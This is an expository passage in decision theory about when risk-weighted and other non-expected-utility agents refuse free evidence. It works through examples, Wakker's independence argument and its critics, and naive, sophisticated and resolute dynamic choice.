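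Rhoda's reason for refusing differs from more familiar reasons for not wanting to know. Buchak sets aside cases in which people lack the time or resources to investigate, or would simply be better off with certain beliefs. Rhoda also differs from Ann, who feared that she would commit the gambler's fallacy. Rhoda expects to respond rationally to the news and finds nothing wrong with the preferences she will have afterwards. The risk of being misled explains exactly how much she would give up to remain ignorant, though philosophers disagree about whether it is enough to justify her refusal.

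If the diagnosis is right, Rhoda should welcome news that could not mislead her. Suppose someone offers to tell her whether she holds ticket 1, instead of whether she holds one of tickets 1–11. If she does hold it, she will take L1 and get 1,000. If she doesn't, she will take L2, which will then yield at least as much as L1 and might yield more. She would get 2,000 on tickets 2–11 and 1,000 on every other ticket, including ticket 1. This prospect is worth 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 1,010 to her, so she would give up as much as 10 utils to hear the answer.

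## Which evidence is refused, and which rival theories refuse it too?

Rhoda would give up 9.9 utils to avoid hearing whether her ticket is among 1–11, but would give up 10 utils to hear whether it is ticket 1. Both pieces of news are free, true and relevant, so something else about them must explain why she avoids one and seeks the other. An example with an unreliable test shows more exactly what she is willing to learn.

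### A test before a gamble

Suppose Rhoda owns some land. She can sell it, which is worth 0.7 to her, or drill for oil, which is worth 1 if she finds any and 0 if she doesn't. Before deciding, she can have a free survey. A positive result would raise her credence in oil to 0.9, and a negative result would lower it to 0.5. She gives a positive result a probability of 0.2.

Her present credence in oil is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. Drilling now is worth 0.58² to her, or about 0.34, so without the survey she sells. After a positive result drilling would be worth 0.81 and she would drill. After a negative result it would be worth 0.25 and she would sell. Accepting the survey therefore gives her 0 with a chance of 0.02, 0.7 with a chance of 0.8, and 1 with a chance of 0.18:

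REU(survey) = 0 + 0.98² × 0.7 + 0.18² × 0.3 ≈ 0.682

This is less than 0.7, so she refuses the survey. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would also sell without the survey, and would also drill only after a positive result. But the expected utility maximizer values the survey at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.74, and accepts it.

Rhoda's answer changes if good news is likely enough. Let q be the chance of a positive result. With the survey, she gets nothing with a chance of 0.1q and finds oil with a chance of 0.9q, so:

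REU(survey) = (1 − 0.1q)² × 0.7 + (0.9q)² × 0.3 = 0.7 − 0.14q + 0.25q²

This is more than 0.7 when 0.25q² > 0.14q, that is, when q > 0.56. (If q is above about 0.84, she would drill even without the survey, but she prefers having the survey to drilling without it, so the threshold is still 0.56.) Her aversion is greatest at q = 0.28, where she would give up almost 0.02 to avoid the survey.

The threshold exists because the loss and the gain shrink at different rates as q falls. The survey misleads her if it is positive but there is no oil. When this outcome is unlikely, she gives it a weight of almost twice its probability, so halving q roughly halves the loss. But she weights the gain by the square of its probability, so halving q cuts the gain to a quarter. If good news is rare enough, the loss therefore exceeds the gain.

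### How conclusive the evidence has to be

The threshold also depends on how much a positive result proves. If the example stays the same except for Rhoda's credence in oil after a positive result, the thresholds are these:

| Credence in oil after a positive result | Rhoda accepts the survey if the chance of a positive result is above |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | (the result would not change her choice) |
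| 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 |

At 0.80, drilling would be worth only 0.64 after a positive result, so she would sell whatever the survey showed and is indifferent to having it. At 0.85, a positive result is just strong enough to make her drill, and she refuses the survey unless she is almost sure that the result will be positive. As the result becomes more reliable, she refuses in fewer cases.

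Buchak also concluded that a risk-avoidant agent may refuse evidence only if it is informative enough to change what she does but not decisive. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) quotes her explanation for an agent already inclined to take a risk. Such an agent needs a higher credence than an expected utility maximizer before she will take it, so she is "more easily talked out of taking a risk". Inconclusive negative evidence might lead her to back out of a risk that would have paid off.

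Rhoda's land also illustrates this. Suppose the buyer offers only 0.5 and her credence in oil is already 0.8. Drilling is worth 0.64 to her, so she would drill. Another free survey has a 0.4 chance of being negative, which would lower her credence in oil to 0.6. Drilling would then be worth only 0.36, so she would sell, although six in ten negative results are false alarms. With the survey, she has a 0.56 chance of finding oil, a 0.4 chance of selling and a 0.04 chance of getting nothing. Together these are worth about 0.62 to her, less than 0.64, so she prefers to drill without the survey. An expected utility maximizer would drill even after a negative result, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and so would be indifferent to the survey.

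Buchak uses this reasoning to defend some kinds of faith, which for her involve acting on a claim without waiting for more evidence. In a letter included in the blog post *Lara Buchak replies* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013), she writes that the available evidence must already support a high credence in the claim, and that any further evidence must not be closely correlated with whether the claim is true.

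"Not decisive" here means only that the results that would change the agent's act are inconclusive. When Rhoda was inclined to sell for 0.7, a negative result left her credence in oil at 0.5, which is far from conclusive. But if a positive result had been conclusive, she would have accepted the survey at any value of q, because after a negative result she would simply have sold, as she was going to do anyway.

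### Why she never refuses the whole truth

Evidence that reveals the exact state of the world is the limiting case, and Rhoda never refuses it. A state here has to be specific enough to settle what each of her options would yield. The proof has four steps:

1. Let a* be the option that she would choose now. If she learns that the state is s, she will pick an option with the highest utility in s, which is at least as high as the utility of a* in s.

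2. Take any level of utility x. In every state where a* yields at least x, her informed choice also yields at least x. The chance of getting at least x is therefore no lower if she looks.

3. The risk function r is increasing, so r of that chance is no lower either.

4. Every improvement in the REU formula therefore has at least as much weight if she looks, so the REU of looking is at least as high as the REU of choosing now. (Both sums can start from the same low level of utility, because any improvement that is certain has a weight of r(1) = 1.)

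The proof requires r to be increasing but places no other condition on its shape. It also doesn't use the averaging step that fails for Rhoda, because the informed choice is at least as good as a* in every state, leaving no loss for her to overweight.

In the original example, the price is 0.7 and Rhoda's credence in oil is 0.58. Suppose someone could tell her for certain whether there is oil. She would get 1 with a chance of 0.58 and 0.7 otherwise, which is worth 0.7 + 0.58² × 0.3, or about 0.80, to her. She would therefore give up 0.10 to learn whether there is oil, but would also give up 0.018 to avoid the survey, which provides only partial information. In *The Value of Information in Anticipated Utility Theory*, the economist Edward Schlee (1990) proved the corresponding result for Quiggin's theory, which economists also call anticipated utility theory. In that theory, perfect information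 never has a negative value, but imperfect information may.

Schlee adds that the exact value of information depends on whether the agent reduces compound lotteries, that is, whether she judges a lottery over lotteries only by the final chance of each prize. Rhoda does, so she values the news about tickets 1–11 at 990.1 rather than 1,008.

### Risk-seeking agents refuse too

An agent with the risk function r(p) = √p, who gives good outcomes more weight than their probability, can refuse free evidence, as a cautious agent can.

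Suppose an event E has a 0.1 chance of occurring. If E occurs, this agent gets either 0.55 for sure or a one-in-four chance of 1, depending on her choice. If E does not occur, she gets 0.55 either way. She can find out for free whether E has occurred before she chooses.

If she learns that E has occurred, the long shot is worth √0.25 = 0.5 to her and she will take the sure 0.55. Looking therefore gives her 0.55 in every case. If she doesn't look, she can choose the long shot, which gives her 0 with a chance of 0.075, 0.55 with a chance of 0.9 and 1 with a chance of 0.025. Its value to her is:

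REU(long shot) = √0.925 × 0.55 + √0.025 × 0.45 ≈ 0.529 + 0.071 = 0.60

She would give up as much as 0.05 to avoid learning whether E has occurred, because learning that it has would make her choose a safer option over the long shot. Before she learns anything, the best outcome has a weight of 0.158, more than six times its probability. Once she knows that E has occurred, its weight is 0.5, only twice its probability given E, which is too little for her to still choose the long shot.

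### Wakker's argument

Both kinds of refusal are instances of a general result. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues without a single formula that anyone who violates the independence axiom will sometimes decline free information. The axiom concerns mixtures such as "a if E, otherwise c", where a and c are lotteries and E is a chance event with a known probability, such as a particular throw of a die. It requires the agent to prefer "b if E, otherwise c" to "a if E, otherwise c" exactly when she prefers b to a. The argument runs as follows:

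1. Suppose someone violates the axiom. She prefers b to a, but prefers "a if E, otherwise c" to "b if E, otherwise c". Wakker notes that every violation can take this form, apart from those in which one of the two preferences is an indifference. He says that those cases are analogous but more tedious to set out.

2. She has to choose between the two mixtures, and can first find out for free whether E has occurred.

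3. If she accepts the information, she will take b when E has occurred, so accepting is the same as choosing "b if E, otherwise c". She likes that mixture less than the one she would choose without the information, so she declines.

For Rhoda, E is the event that her ticket is among 1–11, a and c are both a sure 1,000, and b is a 10/11 chance of 2,000. For the risk-seeking agent, a is the long shot, and b and c are both a sure 0.55. REU maximizers satisfy independence in general only if r(p) = p, which makes them expected utility maximizers. Every other risk function therefore leads the agent to refuse free evidence in some case. Together with Good's theorem, this means that an agent who can compare all lotteries and has transitive and continuous preferences always accepts free information if and only if she maximizes expected utility. Wakker offers this as an argument for the independence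 axiom.

Wakker got the idea from an older argument for independence, which the philosopher Edward McClennen had criticized. According to that argument, an agent should not care whether she chooses before or after the chance event, since the same strategies are open to her either way. McClennen denied that she had to be indifferent. Wakker added that someone who violates independence strictly prefers to choose first, and will turn down information to do so.

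Wakker's proof needs some assumptions, which he makes explicit by answering objections. The information must be free in the sense that Good's theorem requires, and the agent must not value it for making the decision easier to think about. Another objection is that the argument already assumes dynamic consistency, the principle that an agent now agrees with the choices she will make later. This would make the argument pointless, because dynamic consistency is more or less equivalent to independence. Wakker replies that step 3 only requires the agent to foresee that she will take b if she learns that E has occurred. She may wish she could commit to a in advance, but she has no way to do so.

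He also concedes that the argument may look circular, because a defender of the independence axiom could answer any apparent violation by saying that the information must have changed something else the agent cares about.

### The exchange of 1989

A year later the same journal published three comments and a reply. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, pointed out that Wakker's conclusion depends on the assumption that one chance event settles both mixtures. Two lotteries with the same probabilities could instead each have their own event, like separate throws of two dice.

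Another of Rhoda's choices shows why this matters. Whatever she chooses, she has a 0.8 chance of getting 1. If she misses it, option G gives her 0.7, and option H gives her another 0.8 chance of 1. G is worth 0.7 + 0.8² × 0.3 = 0.892 to her. H pays 1 with a probability of 0.96, so it is worth 0.96², or about 0.922, and she prefers it. But if she learned that she had missed the first chance, she would switch to G, because she would prefer the sure 0.7 to a gamble worth 0.64. She therefore doesn't want to learn whether she missed it while she can still switch.

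Suppose instead that G and H each have their own independent draw for the first chance of 1. If she hears the results of both draws before choosing, she can pick an option that has already won, and she falls back on 0.7 only if both have failed, which has a chance of 0.04. Hearing the results is now worth 0.7 + 0.96² × 0.3, or about 0.976, so she wants to hear them. Her preferences between the lotteries are the same as before and still violate independence.

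Sobel considers each place c could have in the agent's ranking and finds that, with separate events, Wakker's conclusion is secure only if c lies strictly between a and b. The conclusion also holds in Rhoda's choice between L1 and L2, where a and c are the same sure 1,000. Sobel concludes that an agent who violates independence need not be in a situation where she would decline information, but that such a situation can always arise. Wakker replies that this is all he meant to claim.

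The decision analyst Irving LaValle, in the same commentaries, accepts the argument and adds a practical problem. Someone who satisfies independence can work backward through a long decision tree, replacing each later part with a single number for its value. This method is unavailable to someone who violates independence, because the replacement may change which option she prefers at the start. LaValle infers that she would need a tree that covered everything she cares about in "the future of the universe". He suspects that most wishes to violate independence come from describing the outcomes badly, for example by leaving out the regret a person expects to feel. Wakker sympathizes but warns that including all such feelings in the outcomes may make them intractable.

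The economist David Kelsey asks whether declining free information is irrational. He imagines that he may carry a gene that would kill him at about 40. He might refuse a test for it, even if the result would not affect what he could do, because he would not want to spend the years until then knowing he would die. Wakker replies that Kelsey should be indifferent to the test if it affected neither his actions nor his utilities, but that his utilities seem to change in this story. If so, the gene test is like the crime novel whose ending the reader would rather not know.

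Kelsey also observes that an expected utility maximizer would pay nothing for the information in Wakker's set-up, because she would make the same choice between a and b with or without it. The set-up can still expose an aversion to information.

### How much information it takes

Wakker's result covers every theory that gives up independence, but it shows only that people who follow such a theory decline some information. Schlee (1991), in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, shows that they need not decline every kind. An agent never refuses perfect information, in any decision, if and only if her preferences satisfy a weak dominance axiom, which states that one lottery is at least as good as another if its prize is at least as good in every state. Schlee assumes that her preferences are continuous, that she judges lotteries by the final chances of each prize,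 and that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the lottery it came from.

The axiom is sufficient for the reason given in Rhoda's case. It is also necessary, because an agent who violates it prefers some lottery z to another, z′, even though z′ is at least as good in every state. If she learns the state before choosing between them, she will pick z′ whatever she learns (assuming she settles ties in its favour). Looking therefore amounts to choosing z′, and since she prefers z, she refuses to look. Hardly anyone defends such preferences, so Schlee thinks his result partly answers Wakker's objection to the rivals of expected utility theory, and that any real disagreement between the theories must be about imperfect information.

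Economists' benchmark for imperfect information is Blackwell's theorem. Blackwell counts one experiment as more informative than another if adding random noise to the first one's results would reproduce the results of the second. The theorem implies that every expected utility maximizer likes the more informative experiment at least as much, whatever decision she faces. Rhoda violates this in the oil example, where she ranks a certain answer first, no information second and the survey last. Hilton (1990), in *Failure of Blackwell's Theorem under Machina's generalization of expected-utility analysis*, deals with agents who become more averse to risk as their prospects improve, which is one common way to account for the Allais preferences. Some of these agents also decline information. Safra and Sulganik (1995), in *On the Nonexistence of Blackwell's Theorem-Type Results with General Preference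 Relations*, found that for many ways of adding information, some decision maker would reject it. They also describe conditions under which information keeps its value.

There is a similar division among theories that keep expected utility but let the choice of an option change the credences used to evaluate it. The philosopher Michael Nielsen proved, in a result Pettigrew sets out, that such a theory always values free evidence if and only if it changes the credences by "imaging". Imaging moves the agent's credence in each possible world to worlds where she chooses the option, in proportions that don't depend on her other credences. Evidential decision theory is one of these theories, but it uses conditional credences instead of imaging, so it doesn't always value free evidence.

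### Different theories refuse different news

Theories that allow the Allais preferences all lead to a refusal in one of the two lottery choices, but not always in the same one. Pettigrew's list of such theories includes weighted-linear utility theory, which the philosophers Chris Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson defend. In this theory each outcome has a weight of its own as well as a utility. The value of an option is the average of its utilities, with each probability multiplied by the outcome's weight:

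V(a) = Σ p · w · u / Σ p · w

Suppose an agent gives getting nothing a weight of 12 and every other prize a weight of 1. L1 is worth 1,000 to her and L2 is worth 1,090/1.11, or about 982. L3 is worth about 10 and L4 about 18. She therefore has the Allais preferences, as Rhoda does. But if she learned that her ticket was among 1–11, a 10/11 chance of 2,000 would be worth only about 909 to her, and she would take the sure 1,000. The news would make her switch from L4 to L3, so she refuses it when choosing between those two. It would not change her choice of L1 over L2, so she has no reason to refuse it there. Rhoda has a reason to refuse it only when choosing between L1 and L2.

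This is because, in weighted-linear utility theory, a mixture of two lotteries always has a value between theirs. If the agent preferred the 10/11 chance of 2,000 to a sure 1,000, she would also have to prefer L2, which mixes the two, to the sure 1,000. REU theory has no such rule, so Rhoda can prefer the chance but reject the mixture.

#### Unknown probabilities

People also violate the Sure-Thing Principle when they don't know the relevant probabilities. In an example from 1961 by Daniel Ellsberg, which Pettigrew works through, an urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. The options pay a prize of £1 million as follows:

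| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prize | Nothing | Nothing |
| B | Nothing | Prize | Nothing |
| C | Prize | Nothing | Prize |
| D | Nothing | Prize | Prize |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. The usual explanation is that they are averse to ambiguity. They know that A wins with a chance of one third and D with a chance of two thirds, but the chances for B and C could be anywhere in a wide range. Suppose they can learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the two options in each pair pay the same. If it isn't, A becomes the same bet as C, and B the same as D. So, as with the Allais preferences, they will want to avoid learning this in one of the two decisions.

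Which decision that is depends on the rule they follow. One candidate, Γ-maximin, represents an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions and requires her to choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. If the prize has a utility of 1, the lowest expected utility is 1/3 for A, 0 for B, 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D, so she has the usual preferences for A over B and D over C. If she learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every function in her set, the chance of red is at least 1/3, while the chance of black could be 0, so she bets on red. This agrees with her choice of A, but it means she would end up with C instead of D, which lowers her guaranteed expectation from 2/3 to 1/3. She would therefore give up as much as a third of the prize's utility to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow before choosing between C and D.

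#### Imprecise credences

In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) ask whether everyone with imprecise credences has to accept such refusals. In their example, two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent can bet that the marble is black, winning 3 if it is and losing 1 if it is white.

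The overall chance of black is exactly 0.5 however the marbles are divided, so the bet has an expected utility of 1. If she first learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet's expected utility ranges from −1 to 3. This change from a precise credence to an imprecise one is called dilation. Under Γ-maximin she declines the bet, because its lowest expected utility is −1 and declining is worth 0. She can foresee that she will decline whichever urn it is, so she would give up any amount of utility less than 1 to avoid learning which one it is.

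Bradley and Steele compare her to a committee in which each member has precise credences. Mrs. Black thinks all the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr. White thinks they are all in urn Y. Good's theorem applies to each of them, so each would welcome the information if deciding alone. But they know the committee will decide by its most pessimistic estimate and refuse the bet, so they agree that it is better not to learn.

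The refusal is therefore partly due to the decision rule. Bradley and Steele consider a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if a single alternative has higher expected utility under every probability function in the agent's set. After Mrs. Black learns which urn it is, this rule allows her either to bet or to decline, and she cannot predict which she will do. By her estimate, learning could be worth anything from −0.5 to 1.5, depending on whether she later bets. Paying a small amount not to learn is worth just under 1, which falls within that range, so the rule allows her either to learn or to pay not to.

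They prove that, in general, the permissive rule sometimes allows an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it. Whatever the evidence shows, the rule still permits the option that a given committee member considers best, because no other option is better by that member's estimate. The committee might therefore act exactly as that member would, in which case, by Good's theorem, the member expects to do at least as well by learning as by choosing now. So no member can be sure that learning is worse.

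Bradley and Steele add that earlier work shows no other rule for imprecise credences does better in this respect. They think paying to avoid evidence is hard to justify, so they prefer a theory that merely permits it to one that requires it. REU theory is like Γ-maximin here, because it requires Rhoda to turn the survey down when the survey is worth 0.682 to her and selling now is worth 0.7.

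## Does refusal depend on how the agent plans ahead?

Rhoda's refusals so far have all depended on a prediction about her own later choice. She turns down the news about tickets 1–11 because she foresees that it would make her switch to L2, and she assumes she cannot prevent the switch. An agent with the same credences, utilities and risk function would have no reason to refuse the news if she did not look that far ahead, or if she decided beforehand to ignore it.

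### Three ways to choose in stages

Decision theorists draw a choice made in stages as a tree. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, use squares for points where the agent chooses and circles for points where she learns something. A plan specifies one branch at every square she might reach. At the first square in Rhoda's tree, she chooses whether to hear the news. If she hears it, she reaches a circle with branches for "yes" and "no", each leading to a square where she chooses L1 or L2. One of her plans is to hear the news, then take L2 if the answer is yes and L1 if it is no.

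An agent may start on the plan she likes best and later want to abandon it. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz 1955) studies this problem for a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over several years and gives less weight to later ones. If the weight falls by the same proportion with each further year of delay, he will still prefer his original plan whenever he reconsiders it. With other patterns he will generally want to change it, even if everything turns out as he expected. Someone who gives special weight to the present may plan to start saving next month but, when the month comes, prefer to wait another.

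Strotz calls a person who never notices this conflict a "spendthrift". Someone who notices it may be able to bind himself, as Strotz did by taking his university salary in twelve payments a year instead of nine, even though he gave up interest he could have used. Someone who cannot bind himself can still look for the best plan among those he will actually follow.

The economist Peter Hammond later named this last strategy sophisticated choice. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, retells Hammond's example of a man considering an addictive drug. The man would most like to take it for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and the worst outcome is addiction. But once he has started, he will prefer to go on. If he chooses naively, he starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. If he is sophisticated, he foresees that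 he would go on, so he never starts.

Edward McClennen developed a third possibility in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even if she would later prefer something else. If the man in Hammond's example can choose resolutely, he tries the drug and stops when he planned to.

Rhoda has no addiction and does not discount the future, but news can reverse her preferences in the same way. Lotito describes the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's version of the Allais choices, with exact times. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and the agent draws one at 9:00. An orange ball pays a fixed prize. If she draws a white ball, she chooses at 9:05 between a sure sum and a 10/11 chance of a larger one. At 8:55 she has to announce which she will take if the ball is white.

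Suppose the orange prize and the sure sum are both 1,000 and the larger sum is 2,000. At 8:55 Rhoda is in effect choosing between L1 and L2, so she announces that she will take the sure sum. At 9:05, with a white ball in her hand, she wants the gamble. Raiffa thought that an agent should give the same answer at both times, whatever the orange prize was. Anyone who does so satisfies the independence axiom, which Rhoda violates.

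### A bonus for listening

Suppose now that Rhoda gets a guaranteed bonus of 1 util if she listens to the news before choosing between L1 and L2. By her present preferences, the best plan is to listen and then take L1 whatever she hears, which gives her 1,001 for certain. Taking L1 without the news is worth 1,000. Listening and switching to L2 after a "yes" is worth 991.1, the value of L2 plus the bonus.

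If Rhoda is resolute, she listens, takes L1 and gets 1,001. If she is naive, she also listens and intends to take L1, but if the answer is yes, she then prefers L2 and takes it. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this switch, so she compares 991.1 with 1,000 and declines to listen.

| | Listens? | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | REU at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Yes | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
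| Sophisticated | No | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Naive | Yes | 1 | 2,001 | 1,001 | 991.1 |

Only the sophisticated agent refuses the evidence. The naive agent does worst by the preferences that all three agents share at the start, but her strategy is not dominated, because no other plan would have given her more on tickets 2–11. The sophisticated agent ends up with 1 util less than the resolute agent in every state. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the sophisticated agent could have followed the resolute agent's plan, and Buchak denies that she could.

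Sophisticated Rhoda objects to switching away from L1, and she would listen if she could rule that out. If she could sign a contract that committed her to L1 before she heard the answer, she would give up anything less than 1 util to sign it, then listen and collect the bonus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens and had his companions tie him to the mast and ignore him if he struggled. Without a contract, Rhoda has to avoid hearing the answer, just as Odysseus's crew, who were not tied, put wax in their ears to avoid hearing the Sirens.

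### News that comes anyway

In a second tree, naive choice does lead to a dominated strategy. Rhoda first chooses between L1 and a sweetened L2, which pays the usual prizes plus 1 util. If she takes the sweetened L2, nothing more happens. If she takes L1, she learns whether her ticket is among 1–11 and may then exchange L1 for plain L2.

At the start, Rhoda values L1 at 1,000 and the sweetened L2 at 991.1. Resolute Rhoda takes L1 and keeps it. Naive Rhoda also takes L1 and means to keep it, but she exchanges it if she learns that her ticket is among 1–11. If her ticket is not among them, L1 and plain L2 both pay 1,000, so her strategy has the same results as plain L2 whether or not she exchanges then. Sophisticated Rhoda foresees that taking L1 would only get her plain L2, which she values at 990.1, so she takes the sweetened L2.

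| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | REU at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute (keeps L1) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sophisticated (sweetened L2) | 1 | 2,001 | 1,001 | 991.1 |
| Naive (L1, then plain L2) | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 990.1 |

The naive agent gets 1 util less in every state than she would have got from the sweetened L2, which she turned down at the first step. Neither of the other strategies is dominated, because L1 gives more utility than the sweetened L2 on ticket 1 and less on every other ticket, and nothing else in the tree is better than either of them in every state.

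Buchak agrees that an agent who chooses naively in this way is irrational, and she defends the preferences of REU maximizers who choose in one of the other two ways. But the news also leaves the sophisticated agent worse off in this tree, where she cannot keep L1 without hearing it. She would give up as much as 8.9 utils to bind herself to L1, or to take L1 without being told anything.

The resolute agent avoids dominated strategies in every tree. She carries out a plan with the highest REU in the tree, and a plan that does worse than another in every state always has a lower REU.

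### Looking without heeding

A resolute agent also never loses by getting free evidence. The proof is short:

1. Let a* be the option that she would choose without looking.

2. If she looks, one of her plans is to take a* whatever she learns. Since the evidence is free, this plan has the same outcome in every state as choosing a* without looking.

3. The best of her plans that begin with looking is therefore at least as good as a*.

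4. She carries out the plan she adopts, so looking is at least as good for her as not looking.

The proof assumes that the agent ranks plans by what they yield in each state and that she will do what she planned. It assumes nothing about r. It also applies to the risk-seeking agent, to someone who follows Γ-maximin and to someone whose evidence does not form a partition. It would apply even to uninformative evidence, such as a horoscope, because a resolute agent can plan to ignore it.

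We seem to learn little about evidence from a result this general. Good's theorem is more informative because it also covers what the agent will do with what she learns. An expected utility maximizer who looks at the evidence could ignore it, but she never needs to, because whatever she learns, she will then prefer an option that, before looking, she would have wanted herself to take in that case. Only this match between her earlier and later preferences depends on how she combines credences and utilities, and it fails for Rhoda.

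Naive Rhoda accepts free evidence because, like the resolute agent, she believes that she will follow the best plan, but step 4 does not hold for her.

In the tree with the bonus, resolute Rhoda doesn't use the news. When she hears that her ticket is among 1–11, L2 looks better to her, but she still takes L1, as she would have without hearing it. Without the bonus, she would be indifferent to hearing the answer. The proof shows that she may hear it, but gives her no reason to act on it. The walker with the umbrella, by contrast, checked the forecast in order to act on it.

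But resolute agents do not have to ignore everything they learn. Suppose Rhoda again owns land that she can sell for 0.7 or drill for a prize of 1. A free survey has three possible results:

| Result | Chance | Credence in oil afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive | 0.1 | 1 |
| Promising | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Poor | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Her present credence in oil is 0.63, so drilling now is worth about 0.40 and without the survey she would sell. After either of the better results she would want to drill. If she is sophisticated, she therefore expects to get nothing with a chance of 0.02, 0.7 with a chance of 0.7, and 1 with a chance of 0.28:

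REU(drill after either good result) = 0.98² × 0.7 + 0.28² × 0.3 ≈ 0.696

This is less than 0.7, so she refuses the survey. If she is resolute, she can plan to drill only after the conclusive result:

REU(drill after the conclusive result only) = 0.7 + 0.1² × 0.3 = 0.703

The resolute agent accepts the survey and gains 0.003, because she can decide in advance to act on the conclusive result and disregard the promising one. The sophisticated agent has to refuse the whole survey because she knows that she would act on the promising result.

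#### Can an agent keep to such a plan?

If the result is promising, the resolute agent has to sell for 0.7 even though drilling is now worth 0.81 to her. Strotz thought it irrational to follow a plan only because it used to be the best one. In his view, people's preferences change over time, and they should act on their new ones.

The economist Mark Machina defended a view on which Rhoda would not have to act against her preferences. As Lotito explains it, an agent like Rhoda should not forget the risks she has already borne, because they can still affect how she values what is left. In Raiffa's example, she would still count the 89 orange balls after drawing a white one, so she would still compare L1 with L2 as whole lotteries and prefer L1. Lotito treats this as substantially the same model as resolute choice, since in both the agent carries out her original plan.

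Both models give up what decision theorists call consequentialism (unrelated to the moral theory of that name), the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. If Rhoda simply had to choose between a sure 1,000 and a 10/11 chance of 2,000, she would take the gamble. After she hears that her ticket is among 1–11, she has the same options and credences, but if she is resolute, she takes the sure 1,000. The only difference is that she might have held one of the other 89 tickets.

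Philosophers who defend sticking to plans have mostly been thinking about temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Bratman's view that a rational planner avoids changing a plan in ways she will later regret. This gives someone saving for retirement a reason not to spend this month's contribution, but it gives Rhoda little reason to keep L1, because if she switches after a "yes", she will be glad she did on ten tickets out of eleven.

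McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier offer Rhoda more support. They hold that being rational means following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, even when it requires an action that doesn't best serve them. Rhoda gets 1,001 from resolute deliberation and 1,000 from sophisticated deliberation.

The same reasoning leads to a more doubtful conclusion in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon that would make her ill for a day. She will be paid by the morning and may keep the money whether or not she drinks. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that she should form the intention and then drink. Many people find this absurd, since by the afternoon drinking gets her nothing. Rhoda's position after the news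 is similar, because she already has the bonus and keeping L1 means taking what she now regards as the worse lottery.

### Evaluating one stage at a time

Naive, sophisticated and resolute Rhoda all rank plans by the final outcome each would produce in each state. Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption reduction. They show that an agent whose preferences violate a principle like the Sure-Thing Principle cannot always satisfy both reduction and consequentialism and also carry out the plan she ranked highest. Naive Rhoda abandons her plan, and resolute Rhoda gives up consequentialism. Sophisticated Rhoda considers only plans she would carry out. An agent can also avoid the conflict by giving up reduction.

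*Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger 2010) builds on work by the economist Uzi Segal and studies agents who evaluate a tree one stage at a time, starting with the last. Such an agent replaces each lottery in the last stage with its certainty equivalent, the sure prize she values as much as the lottery. She then treats these sure prizes as the outcomes of the stage before and applies her usual formula again. Since Rhoda's utilities equal the prizes, her certainty equivalent for a lottery is its REU.

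Judged this way, the news about tickets 1–11 is worth about 1,008 to Rhoda even without a bonus, compared with 1,000 for L1, so she listens. If the answer is yes, she takes L2, as planned. She never wants to change her plan, because she valued each later choice by the preferences she will have when she makes it.

This agent accepts free evidence whenever the option she would otherwise choose is completely safe. She can still take that option whatever she learns, so every possible result leaves her with something worth at least as much. Since the REU of a lottery is never below the value of its worst outcome, getting the evidence is at least as good as choosing without it. She therefore accepts the two-result survey that Rhoda refused when inclined to sell her land for 0.7. A positive result had a 0.2 chance and would have made drilling worth 0.81, so the survey is worth 0.7 + 0.2² × 0.11,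 or about 0.704.

She becomes averse to news when she already holds a gamble. Suppose she has a 0.5 chance of winning 1 and will otherwise get 0. Without any news, the gamble is worth 0.5² = 0.25 to her. Someone then offers to tell her something that will move her chance of winning to 0.8 or to 0.2, with equal probability. After good news the gamble would be worth 0.64 and after bad news 0.04. Hearing the news is therefore worth:

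0.04 + 0.5² × (0.64 − 0.04) = 0.19

She would give up 0.06 to avoid hearing the news, even if she has no decision to make and her overall chance of winning stays at 0.5. She dislikes hearing it because she gives extra weight to bad outcomes twice, first by giving bad news a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and then by giving extra weight to losing after either answer. The risk of being misled cannot explain this, because the news will not affect what she does.

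Her aversion is strongest for news that is about halfway between useless and conclusive:

| Chance of winning after the news | Value of the gamble with the news |
|---|---|
| 0.5 in either case | 0.25 |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.25 |

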